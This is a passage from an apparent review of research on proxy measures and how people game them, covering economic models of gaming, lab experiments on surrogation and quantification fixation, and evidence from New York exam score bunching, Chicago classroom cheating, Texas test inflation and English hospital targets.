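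|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

Pupils learn more with each row, so an official who watched scores, or even learning, would see steady improvement. The loss is in the cost of teachers' effort, half of which goes into drilling. The ministry ultimately bears that cost because it must pay teachers enough to keep them in the job.

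A measure can be highly correlated with a goal and still have a large angle to it, meaning that people's actions affect the two in different proportions. Gibbons, following Baker, compares a company's accounting earnings with its share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so paying managers for earnings encourages them to neglect the long run.

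### Why higher stakes make a score less informative

The models so far are about getting people to do the right work. A college that uses a test to award scholarships has a different aim: it wants to learn how well prepared each applicant already is. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem with a score of the form

x = η + sγ,

where η is the applicant's true preparation, γ is skill at gaming the test and s is the stakes. (In the paper s is itself a product of the weight the college puts on the score and a constant for how easy the score is to manipulate.) This is the earlier sum M = G + E with an error that grows as more depends on the result.

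If preparation and gaming skill are independent and each has variance 1, preparation accounts for 1 / (1 + s²) of the variance in scores. The figures below are for the best of 100 applicants when both quantities are normally distributed.

| Stakes | Share of score variance due to preparation | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.81 | 2.25 |
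| 1 | 50% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 20% | 5.61 | 1.12 |

Because applicants differ in how well they can game their scores, the college admits worse applicants even as the winning scores rise. If everyone gamed equally well, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the college could still rank applicants perfectly.

How well ratings reflect quality also depends on how quality correlates with gaming skill. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers on a shopping site who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which would make quality and gaming skill negatively correlated. If that correlation is −0.8 and the stakes are 1, the correlation between ratings and quality is still positive, at 0.32. At stakes of 2 it falls to −0.45, so a better rating is a sign of a worse product.

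Suppose the college notices the gaming and adjusts. It starts by giving scores a weight of 1, which was right before anything depended on them. In the example with variances of 1, its average squared error is then as large as if it ignored the scores and gave everyone the same scholarship. When it re-estimates the weight from new data, it gets 0.5. Applicants game less at that weight, so the next estimate is 0.8, and the process settles at about 0.68. The college is now making the best use of the scores it receives, but they leave about a third of the variation in preparation unexplained. Frankel and Kartik prove that a slightly lower weight, here 0.59, would reduce the error further because it discourages gaming. A college with many rivals may be unable to keep its weight that low, since it would be making worse use of its applicants' scores than they do.

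*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that when stakes are higher, people's measured behaviour reveals more about their ability to game the measure and less about what they would have done anyway. It also finds that showing the data to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. If landlords begin to check credit scores, for example, borrowers have more reason to manipulate them, and banks may learn less from them. The conclusion can reverse if the decision-maker values the gaming skill itself. A college might reasonably want students who are good at preparing for tests, because they will face more tests.

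### Gaming, improvement and who bears the cost

Frankel and Kartik assume that any points applicants gain by responding to the stakes are worthless, but people can also respond by actually improving. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies people who change what an algorithm observes about them to get a favourable decision. In some of its models, people can choose between gaming and real improvement.

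*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that accepts applicants who score above a threshold. When improving is easy enough, applicants some way below the threshold improve, while those just below it manipulate their scores, because a small manipulation is likely to get them over. The paper notes a possible parallel in education, where students who cheat typically have higher grades. The pattern of behaviour depends only on how difficult and how effective improvement and manipulation are. Moving the threshold changes which applicants improve or manipulate, but not the overall pattern. A college that wants applicants to study instead of cheat therefore has to make studying easier or cheating harder, because raising the pass mark alone is not enough.

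Gaming may also be easier for some groups than for others. Frankel and Kartik point out that a better socioeconomic position helps with both school preparation and the resources for taking tests. Suppose 100 richer and 100 poorer applicants compete for 60 college places, and preparation is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in each group. A place is worth 1 to everyone. Coaching raises scores without adding to preparation, and each point costs a richer family 0.5 and a poorer family 1, because the poorer family gives up more to pay for it. Richer applicants will then buy up to two points and poorer applicants up to one. The college has to raise its cutoff from 7 to 8.5 to admit only 60 applicants.

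| | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Places without coaching | 30 | 30 |
| Places with coaching | 35 | 25 |
| Preparation needed for a place, with coaching | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Cost of coaching | 10 | 5 |
| Places minus cost of coaching | 25 | 20 |
| Change from 30 | −5 | −10 |

Both groups lose, and the poorer group loses twice as much. Five poorer applicants lose their places to five richer ones who are less well prepared. Those five richer applicants are the only people who gain, and they spend most of the gain on coaching. Many others pay for coaching to win places they would have won without it. The college would hardly notice, since its students' average preparation falls only from 8.50 to 8.46. Different numbers would change the size of these effects, and if coaching taught something useful, part of its cost would pay for learning.

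### When others copy the winners

In all these models people work out what the measure rewards and act on it. Practices that raise a proxy can also spread when nobody does this. Suppose one school in ten drills old test questions, failing schools close, and new schools copy the successful ones. If drilling schools leave twice as many successors as the others in each round, they make up 78% of schools after five rounds and 99% after ten, even if no head teacher ever changes methods. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* cites a similar model of scientific research by Smaldino and McElreath. In that model, scientists compete on publications, less rigorous methods produce more of them, and those methods come to dominate although no scientist adopts them in response to incentives.

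*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) combines this kind of selection with individual choice in a computer simulation. Each agent has a talent, a level of effort and a practice, which is a direction between serving the proxy and serving the goal. In every round, agents first set their effort based on their rank on the proxy and a moral motive to serve the goal. Offspring of the winners then replace some of the losers, with practices that differ slightly from their parents'. The fraction of agents who count as losers measures how intense the competition is.

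Like Baker, Braganza describes the quality of a proxy by its angle to the goal, and defines the information in the proxy as the cosine of that angle. At 45 degrees the cosine is 0.71, and even agents who care only about the proxy advance the goal considerably. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative, and the same agents harm the goal.

The 2019 simulation tends towards a fairly stable level of corruption, despite the word "inevitable" in the title. That level depends on the information in the proxy and the strength of the moral motive. The 2022 version reports that this motive can hold back selection that would otherwise push practices all the way to the proxy. It uses the term "lock-in" for the state in which competition limits people's ability to pursue a shared goal, and suggests that lock-in may be why the journal impact factor survives widespread dissatisfaction among researchers.

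The simulation shows that such an equilibrium is possible, but its level depends on the strength of a motive that nobody has measured in scientists or bankers. The simulation also assumes that agents know what the goal requires even when the proxy does not capture it. That may be true of a teacher who knows that drilling wastes time, but it is less likely to be true of a researcher who sincerely believes that a small sample is enough. Braganza also acknowledges that competition is most likely to erode the parts of a goal that are hardest to quantify, so much of the evidence for erosion consists of interviews, editorials and surveys.

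### What records can test

If people respond to a measure, its errors should change when the stakes change. Selection alone makes winners look better than they are but leaves everyone else's scores unchanged. Useful data therefore cover the same institutions before and after a reward begins, and preferably include a second test with no stakes. If teachers respond by teaching better, scores on both tests should improve. If they game the official test, its scores should rise faster than those on the second test. If they move time between tasks, as in the multitask model, results in untested subjects should fall, although they could rise where the subjects support each other. However, pupils may simply try harder on a test that counts, which could also make its scores rise faster.

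Frankel and Kartik's model implies that a test score should predict later outcomes, such as university grades, less well after the stakes rise. A fair comparison has to include everyone who took the test, because scores correlate weakly with outcomes among the highest scorers even when nobody games the test.

A cutoff should visibly distort the distribution of scores. In the coaching example, 30 of the 60 successful applicants score exactly 8.5, and unusually few applicants score just below it. Rewards for reaching a target can distort results over time in a similar way. Gibbons quotes an account of the food company H.J. Heinz, whose division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the company.

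Pay records could help decide between competing economic models. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict weak incentives on every task when one of two competing tasks is hard to measure. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, argue that a firm can instead keep strong profit incentives if it hires a manager who cares more than its owners do about the badly measured goal, such as social impact. In their basic model, managers with a stronger bias towards impact should have stronger profit incentives. They contrast this with Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which people who care more about impact choose equal or weaker profit incentives. Testing these predictions is difficult because matching between firms and managers can alter the pattern, and managers may exaggerate or understate their commitment to impact.

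Testing Braganza's model requires records that follow individual laboratories or schools over many years. Individual laboratories should change their methods if people are responding to incentives. If selection is responsible, each laboratory may work much as before, while the field changes because careful laboratories close and the students of prolific ones open their own.

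## Laboratory experiments on how numbers change judgement

In the multitask model, a teacher with a bonus for test results spends every hour on the tested subject but still knows that writing matters. Psychologists and accounting researchers have run experiments to find out whether a metric can change what people believe as well as what they do. If it can, removing a bonus may not bring back the old behaviour, and a metric could distort decisions even where nobody earns a bonus.

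### Answering an easier question

Much of this research starts from attribute substitution, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out in 2002. When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. A parent who wonders whether a school teaches well may instead judge whether its scores are high. This can happen when a quality is hard to assess, something related comes readily to mind, and the person does not consciously reject the substitute. Proxy metrics make the switch likely because institutions adopt them when a goal is hard to observe and then display the numbers widely.

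Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, applied the idea to managers and coined the term surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the goal. Surrogation is easy to confuse with gaming because both can produce the same behaviour. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, illustrates surrogation with lecturers who raise marks towards the end of a semester to get better ratings from their students. This would be gaming, however, if the lecturers knew their teaching was no better.

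Experimenters can vary people's pay to test whether they favour a measure only because they are paid on it, or because of surrogation, which means treating the measure as if it were the strategy it represents. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when they paid managers on a single measure of a strategy than when they paid them on several. Participants still tended to favour the measure when the researchers removed the incentive, and when favouring it meant giving up money. Participants who cared only about their pay would have had no reason to do so in either case.

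Pay makes surrogation worse but is not its only cause. In a later experiment, *Surrogation*, the presence of a measure produced the effect even with no pay attached to it. The same work supports the explanation that people surrogate because it takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. A head teacher who equates learning with a test score can compare one number from year to year without having to ask each time what the test missed.

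Brain scans give this explanation some indirect support. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, the difference in brain activity between reading about measures and reading about strategies resembled the difference between reading concrete and abstract words. More brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. The paper treats this association as confirmation that more thought can reduce surrogation, but people who answered slowly may have trusted the measure less to begin with.

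Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers because deliberation is a large part of choosing. This null result also complicates the effort explanation, since deliberation should have reduced surrogation if thinking harder were enough. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and investment decisions had opportunity costs.

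### Pay and culture at a water plant

Akinyele tested whether an organisation's culture, as well as its pay, affects surrogation. He recruited 80 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played the general manager of a city water plant that wanted to cut costs, and chose one of nine ways of treating the water. All nine met the numerical standard but might still lower the water's quality. The number of the chosen option, from 1 to 9, was the measure of surrogation.

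Half the participants read that the city council was rigid and pursued savings whatever the consultant warned, while the other half read that it was flexible and took warnings into account. Akinyele also paid half of each group a fixed $5 for the decision and the other half 20% of the savings in an experimental currency.

Culture made little difference to the average choice, which was 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one (p = 0.345). But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 40 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 2.4, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.5. Akinyele also suggests that the participants may not have absorbed the culture described to them, or that the pay may have outweighed its effect.

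The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Akinyele attributes this to inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one thing fail to notice another. But because the bonus depended directly on the choice, a participant who saw the risk clearly and wanted the money would have chosen the same way, so the experiment cannot separate surrogation from self-interest.

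### Working for points

People can also work for higher numbers even when they know exactly what those numbers will buy. In 2003, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues called this medium maximisation. A medium is a token, such as points or money, that people earn and then exchange for something they want. People maximise the medium when they work for more of it even though the extra does not get them a better outcome.

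In one experiment, participants chose between a short task and a slightly longer one that earned more points. Points from the short task bought vanilla ice cream, and points from the longer one bought pistachio. Most people preferred vanilla, and without points most chose the short task. Adding points led more people to choose the longer task, so some worked longer for the flavour they liked less.

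The points gave participants no new information about the ice cream, so the result is hard to explain as a sensible inference from the number. But ice cream is a small prize, and people might be less influenced by the points if they cared more about the outcome.

### The same facts in different formats

Official decisions often combine numbers with unquantified information, such as a school's test score and an inspector's written description of its lessons. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants in total, on how this mixture affects choices. The researchers preregistered each experiment, meaning they recorded the plan before collecting the data. In the main design, people chose between two options, each better on one attribute. The researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number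 and presented the other in words, icons or a bar chart.

One experiment asked 1,000 people to choose between two imaginary hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Some participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew that prices ranged from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5. When the ratings were numeric, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numeric.

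Chang and colleagues call this shift quantification fixation, meaning that people give an attribute more weight because it appears as a number. They found it in very different kinds of decisions.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it when its stronger attribute was numeric | Share choosing it when its weaker attribute was numeric | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
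| Summer intern | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference location | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion | More likely to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Hiring for a cash bonus | Better maths score, worse angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| $1 donation, in person | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
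| $1 donation, US national sample | Better on finance, worse on culture | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

In the promotion experiment, 2,000 participants chose between two software engineers. One was 95% likely to advance and 70% likely to stay with the firm; the other was 80% likely to advance and 90% likely to stay. Two comparison groups saw both attributes in the same format. When both were numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. When both were in words, 32.7% did, which was not a significant difference. Only the mixed formats changed the choice much. The share choosing that engineer was 44.2% when only advancement was a number and 21.8% when only retention was.

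Vague wording probably does not explain this result, because the researchers told participants exactly what each phrase meant ("almost certain" was 95%, for example). A firm that put a number only on the likelihood of advancement could therefore promote different people from a firm that put numbers on both attributes, even if their managers had the same information and priorities.

### When the choice costs money

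To test whether people choose more carefully when their own money is at stake, Chang and colleagues had 1,000 participants each hire one of two real online workers. The workers had already played a maths game (in fact a mental rotation task), a game about judging angles, and a trivia quiz. Participants saw the workers' scores on the first two games and earned five cents for each trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. For example, one worker might have scored 8 out of 10 in maths and 5 out of 10 in angles, and the other the reverse.

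Fixation persisted, although the 12-point shift was the smallest in the table. It also cost some participants money. The maths score predicted trivia performance better than the angles score did, and participants earned an average of 28 cents when the maths score was numeric, compared with 26 cents when the angles score was numeric. The loss was only 2 cents, though the bonus could double a participant's basic pay.

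Giving extra weight to a number can therefore help if the number is the more useful piece of information. It becomes risky when an institution quantifies whatever is easiest to count. Chang and colleagues give the example of cancer treatment, where expected survival is naturally expressed as a number but quality of life is not.

Chang and colleagues also tested the charity choice outside the laboratory, using a Facebook and Instagram advertisement that invited people to vote on which charity should receive $1,000. They wanted 1,000 voters but attracted 236. The charity with the better finance score won 48.3% of votes when that score was numeric and 35.6% when the culture score was numeric instead. The difference is similar in size to those in the other experiments, but it narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.065), so calling it a replication, as they do, slightly overstates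 the result.

### Why numbers get extra weight

Chang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to comparison fluency, meaning how easily people can use information to judge differences. People can easily see that 8 out of 10 is three more than 5 out of 10, but to compare two partly filled bars they first have to estimate the lengths. If people give more weight to easy comparisons, making the numbers harder to compare should weaken the effect.

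In one experiment, 2,000 people chose between two proposals for a public park. One proposal offered more benefit to the community and the other was more efficient. Participants saw one of these attributes as numbers and the other as a bar chart. For the numbers, some participants saw simple scores, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw 51/68 and 23/92, which are the same proportions but harder to read.

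| Format of the scores | Chose the higher-benefit park when benefit was numeric | Chose it when efficiency was numeric | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Awkward | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 |

The difference changed direction when the fractions were awkward, although Chang and colleagues describe this as a weakening of quantification fixation. People seem to have given the fractions less weight than the bars. This supports the idea that ease of comparison matters more than the presence of digits. A second experiment with different values also found that awkward numbers weakened the effect.

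The numeric format had a larger effect on people who felt more comfortable with numbers. In the US national sample, 602 adults took a short numeracy test and rated their own comfort with numbers, for example by saying how good they were at calculating a 15% tip. At the average level of comfort, the numeric format shifted the choice by about 30 percentage points, and each extra point on the six-point comfort scale added about 10 more. Test scores made no detectable difference. Officials who are comfortable with numbers may therefore be more susceptible than colleagues who dislike them.

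Another explanation is that people take a number as a hint that an attribute may be important, because somebody bothered to measure it. Chang and colleagues tested this with a choice between restaurants that involved a trade-off between cost and travel time. They asked 500 people which attribute mattered more. The share who answered cost was 72.4% when cost was numeric and 76.4% when travel time was. A formal test indicated that any real difference was smaller than 10.5 points, whereas changing the format in the same scenario had shifted actual choices by about 26 points.

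That makes the hint unlikely to explain the whole shift but does not rule it out, because participants could only say which attribute came first. Someone might give travel time more weight because it was numeric and still rank cost above it.

*Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* describes tests of several other explanations. Fixation persisted when the number was a range, such as $25 to $45, so it does not depend on apparent precision. It also persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds and the bar charts had tick marks. People remembered numeric attributes only slightly better than the others (93.3% correct against 91.7%), and this difference did not account for their choices.

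One of these supplementary experiments fits the theory less well. Each participant saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. Numeric ratings raised bookings of the expensive hotel from 40.2% to 72.4%. If participants gave more weight to numbers, they should have booked the cheap hotel more often when its price was numeric, because price was its advantage. Instead, 45.4% booked it when the price was numeric and 49.6% when the rating was, which is not a significant difference. The statistical interaction supports the prediction, but it comes almost entirely from the expensive hotel. Some participants may simply have found "$400" more off-putting than four cash symbols.

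### Targets and motivated reasoning

A target could also affect how people treat evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, and motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to be true. A head teacher whose bonus depends on scores has a motive to believe that scores measure learning well.

Jeremiah Bentley's 2019 experiment found that paying participants on a measure led them to distort their decisions in its favour. This distortion partly explained a change in their beliefs about how the measure related to the outcome it stood for, a pattern that fits motivated reasoning. Bentley's explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Because people cannot undo a past decision, they can ease this discomfort by deciding that the measure was a good guide after all.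 Strategic Finance's account of this research, *let me explain!*, notes that asking people to explain their choices can reduce the distortion.

In the attribute substitution account, people first confuse the measure with the goal and then make bad decisions. In Bentley's account, the bad decisions can come first. A teacher might start drilling test questions only for the bonus and later come to believe that drilling is good teaching. Both processes could occur in the same organisation, and someone who began observing after the confusion and the bad decisions were both present would find it hard to tell which came first.

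*Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments showing that the way an organisation evaluates people can also change which information they use. Participants assessed a subsidiary company, knowing they would be evaluated on a written justification. Some had to justify the process they had used, and others had to explain how their recommendation served the organisation's objectives.

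In one experiment, researchers showed people the same financial figures either as large numbers of small units or as small numbers of large units, much like writing 5,000 thousand or 5 million. People who had to justify their process made higher profit estimates and investment recommendations when they saw the larger numbers. The format made no statistically detectable difference for those who had to refer to the organisation's objectives.

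In the other experiment, all participants saw the same net income for the subsidiary, but for some it came from lasting sources and for others it was propped up by temporary ones. Judgements differed less between the two cases among participants who had to justify their process, because they relied more on the net income figure. Zureich (2020), in *The Effect of Using Narrow versus Broad Performance Measures on Employee Decision-Making*, likewise concludes from an experiment that the breadth of a measure affects how employees process information as well as their incentives.

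These results show that evaluation can narrow people's attention, which is different from bias towards a preferred conclusion. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had no obvious reason to want the larger profit estimate. The experiments by He and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues also gave people a fixed set of information, so they could not test whether a target makes someone search for good news or explain away bad news. Researchers would need to let participants choose which evidence to examine and give only some of them a target.

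Targets can also lead people to lie. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, participants made words from anagrams over seven rounds and reported how many they had found. Paying participants for reaching a target produced about as many correct words as paying them per word or offering a tournament bonus, but significantly more false claims. People usually know when they claim words they did not find, so the experiment is evidence about honesty and provides little evidence about whether targets change beliefs.

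### How far the results carry

Most of Chang and colleagues' experiments were online surveys that took two or three minutes and paid about 30 or 40 cents. People deciding on a real promotion may think harder, and their colleagues may challenge them. However, the effect also appeared among 701 people who made real donation choices in person, although the stakes were small, and it was largest in the US national sample. It is therefore not limited to online workers making quick, hypothetical decisions.

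The experiments also used close choices, so their large effects do not show that numbers dominate decisions in general. When one candidate is better in every respect, giving one attribute extra weight does not change the choice. The effects matter most near a cutoff, where an institution is choosing between candidates with different strengths and a small change in weight can decide the result.

Chang and colleagues tried to make the numeric and non-numeric descriptions equally informative so that they could isolate the effect of format. Outside the laboratory, one is usually more informative than the other, so relying on the number is not always a mistake. A test score based on hundreds of answers, for example, may deserve more weight than an inspector's impression after a morning's visit. People also do not always give numbers more weight. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which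 the story of one victim drew more sympathy than statistics about many, and they suggest that people may resist numbers in moral decisions or when choosing a romantic partner.

Managers might correct some of these errors with experience, because they make many decisions and can learn from the consequences. Chang and colleagues' participants typically made one decision and never saw what followed. But learning requires feedback about the goal, and organisations use proxies because such feedback is scarce. A head teacher who cuts writing lessons to prepare pupils for a test will see the new scores within a year, but may never find out how much worse the pupils write.

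## Records and surveys from schools, hospitals and science

People rarely admit to altering scores, so researchers who study gaming outside the laboratory look for its side effects in ordinary records. One of the clearest side effects appears around pass marks, where a point or two can decide whether a pupil graduates.

### Exam scores that bunch at the pass mark

The Regents Examinations are high school exit exams in New York State, scored from 0 to 100. For much of the 2000s, pupils needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the lowest diploma and at least 65 for the more prestigious Regents diploma. Teachers marked their own school's papers and had to re-mark any maths or science paper that scored between 60 and 64. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010 in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*.

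If nobody adjusts the marks, the number of pupils should change smoothly from one score to the next. Pupils cannot aim for exactly 65, because only the markers have the chart that converts raw points into a final score. A shortage of scores just below 65 and a surplus at or just above it are therefore evidence that the markers adjusted some marks.

To measure this bunching, Dee and colleagues counted the pupils at each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores near the pass marks. They then used the curve to estimate how many pupils would have received each omitted score. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 pupils at every score from 60 to 65, but the actual counts are 600 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,000 at 65, the pass mark. That is 2,000 fewer pupils than estimated below the pass mark and 2,000 more at it, so teachers probably raised the scores of 2,000 of the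 5,000 pupils who would have narrowly failed.

Teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, which amounted to about 6% of all core exams. This share was 24% at the school in the 10th percentile and 56% at the school in the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero.

If the second marking had only corrected real mistakes, it would have lowered some scores as well as raised others, and the corrections would not have stopped at the pass mark. In maths and science, where teachers could add a single point, almost all the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65. Scores on the city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, showed no such jump. The method cannot detect generosity that was equal at every score, because the curve would stay smooth.

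The economic models suggest that teachers will raise more scores when their school or their pay depends on the results. Dee and colleagues tested this in four ways and found no sign of it.

| Comparison | Share of narrow fails raised under more pressure | Share raised under less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After and before school accountability systems | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Schools that missed and met federal progress targets | 44.1% | 43.8% |
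| Schools the city graded D or F, and A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with and without staff bonuses tied partly to results | 41.3% | 44.2% |

Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The habit also seems to have belonged to particular groups of teachers, since subject departments that raised many scores in 2004–2006 tended to do so again in 2007–2009, but mainly where the same teachers had stayed. These results show that people can distort a proxy even when they have little to gain for themselves. They don't show that stakes are irrelevant, because the exams mattered a great deal to pupils throughout.

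Among pupils close to a pass mark, teachers were less likely to raise the scores of Black and Hispanic pupils, and of pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour. To find out whether this happened within schools, Dee and colleagues randomly reassigned these characteristics in the data among pupils who took the same exam at the same school. The behaviour gap disappeared, which suggests that teachers had used what they knew about individual pupils. About half the ethnic gap remained, so part of it came from differences between schools. The rest arose within schools, though other characteristics that vary with ethnicity could explain it.

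Raising a score helped some pupils and hurt others. Using a later change in the marking rules, Dee and colleagues estimate that it made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma. Pupils who failed usually studied the material again and retook the exam, and some then scored much higher. Pupils whose teachers had raised their scores to a pass missed that extra study. A school could therefore graduate more pupils even though some of them learned less.

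### Suspicious answers in Chicago classrooms

Bunching of scores at a pass mark is little help in detecting altered answers when whoever altered them wasn't aiming for that mark. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this kind of cheating in Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. Their data covered more than 40,000 classroom-years and included every pupil's answer to every question on a multiple-choice test of basic skills.

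Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating in one classroom where a large group of pupils gave identical answers to a run of consecutive questions. The class had gained an average of 1.7 years of progress since the previous test, and its scores fell the following year. The researchers turned these two signs, identical answers and a temporary jump in scores, into general measures of cheating.

The first measure is for gains that do not last. It ranks each class's gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and combines two years:

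score swing = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year gets 1.71. Pupils keep much of what they really learn, so a class with an excellent teacher might be at 0.95 and then 0.60, which gives 1.06.

The second measure combines four signs in the answers themselves:

- an improbable block of identical answers, given the pupils' other scores and backgrounds
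- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- similarity concentrated in a few questions
- pupils who miss easy questions but get hard ones right.

Neither measure proves cheating, since some honest classes will look odd by chance. Jacob and Levitt used how often the two occur together to estimate how many classes cheated, without having to decide which ones. Suspicious answers and large score swings were only weakly related across most classrooms, but large swings suddenly became much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. They extended the weak relationship from the middle of the range to predict how many of these classes would have large swings without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. For example, if the prediction is 60 out of 1,000 classes with highly suspicious answers, but 280 have large swings, the estimate is 220 cheating classes.

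They put the total at 4–5% of classrooms a year, which they regard as a minimum. When they altered real answer sheets to test their method, it flagged only 4% of classes in which they had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the pupils. Even when they corrected six answers for half the class, it flagged fewer than 60%. It wrongly flagged only 2% of classes in which they simulated an equally large improvement from good teaching.

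In 2002 the school district let them check the method directly. A few weeks after the official test, more than 100 classrooms took another test under conditions that prevented staff from cheating. The table gives the average gains in reading since the previous year, in points on the test's standard scale.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
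| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The first group lost more than half its gain, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept all of theirs. The second group's official gains looked ordinary, but its pupils had fallen behind, so cheating had probably hidden poor teaching.

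In Chicago, cheating rose in low-scoring classes after the district attached penalties to test results. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to make pupils in some grades repeat a year if their scores were too low. On any given test, about 1.1% of classrooms met Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition of cheating. In classes well below average, one policy raised that rate by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65. The rate did not change significantly in higher-scoring classes, which had little to fear from either policy. Cheating was also less common where it was harder to do, as in mixed-grade classes that took two different versions of the test.

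The findings in New York and Chicago may differ because teachers manipulated scores in different ways. In New York, where the system required second marking, a teacher could add a point to an essay's score and regard it as kindness. Filling in a child's multiple-choice answers, as in Chicago, is harder to excuse, so a threat to the school may have mattered more there.

### Comparing two tests of the same skills

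Drilling pupils on old test questions leaves no suspicious answer patterns, but it should raise scores on the official test faster than on a second test with no stakes.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the Texas state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils. State test scores affected graduation and the evaluation of teachers and schools, and their rapid rise had become known as the "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the federal test. The gap between white pupils and Black and Hispanic pupils also narrowed on the state test but not on the federal test.

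The extra gain on the state test may not all be false. The two tests cover somewhat different skills, and pupils may have tried harder on the state test as more came to depend on it. Some of the improvement was clearly real, since Texas pupils improved substantially more than pupils nationwide on the federal test in fourth-grade maths, although their gains on the state test were larger still.

A report from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found that results on high-stakes and low-stakes tests in Florida were strongly correlated, both in their levels and in their yearly gains, and concluded that the high-stakes test was an accurate measure. But a correlation cannot detect inflation that affects every school in the same way. If each school's gain on the high-stakes test were twice its gain on the low-stakes test, the correlation would be perfect, but the high-stakes gains would still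 be twice as large as they should be. The Florida result is therefore stronger evidence that the test could identify which schools improved most than that it measured how much they improved.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began publishing annual star ratings for health service organisations in England. The ratings summarised performance on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare its reported successes with the evidence of gaming.

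The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

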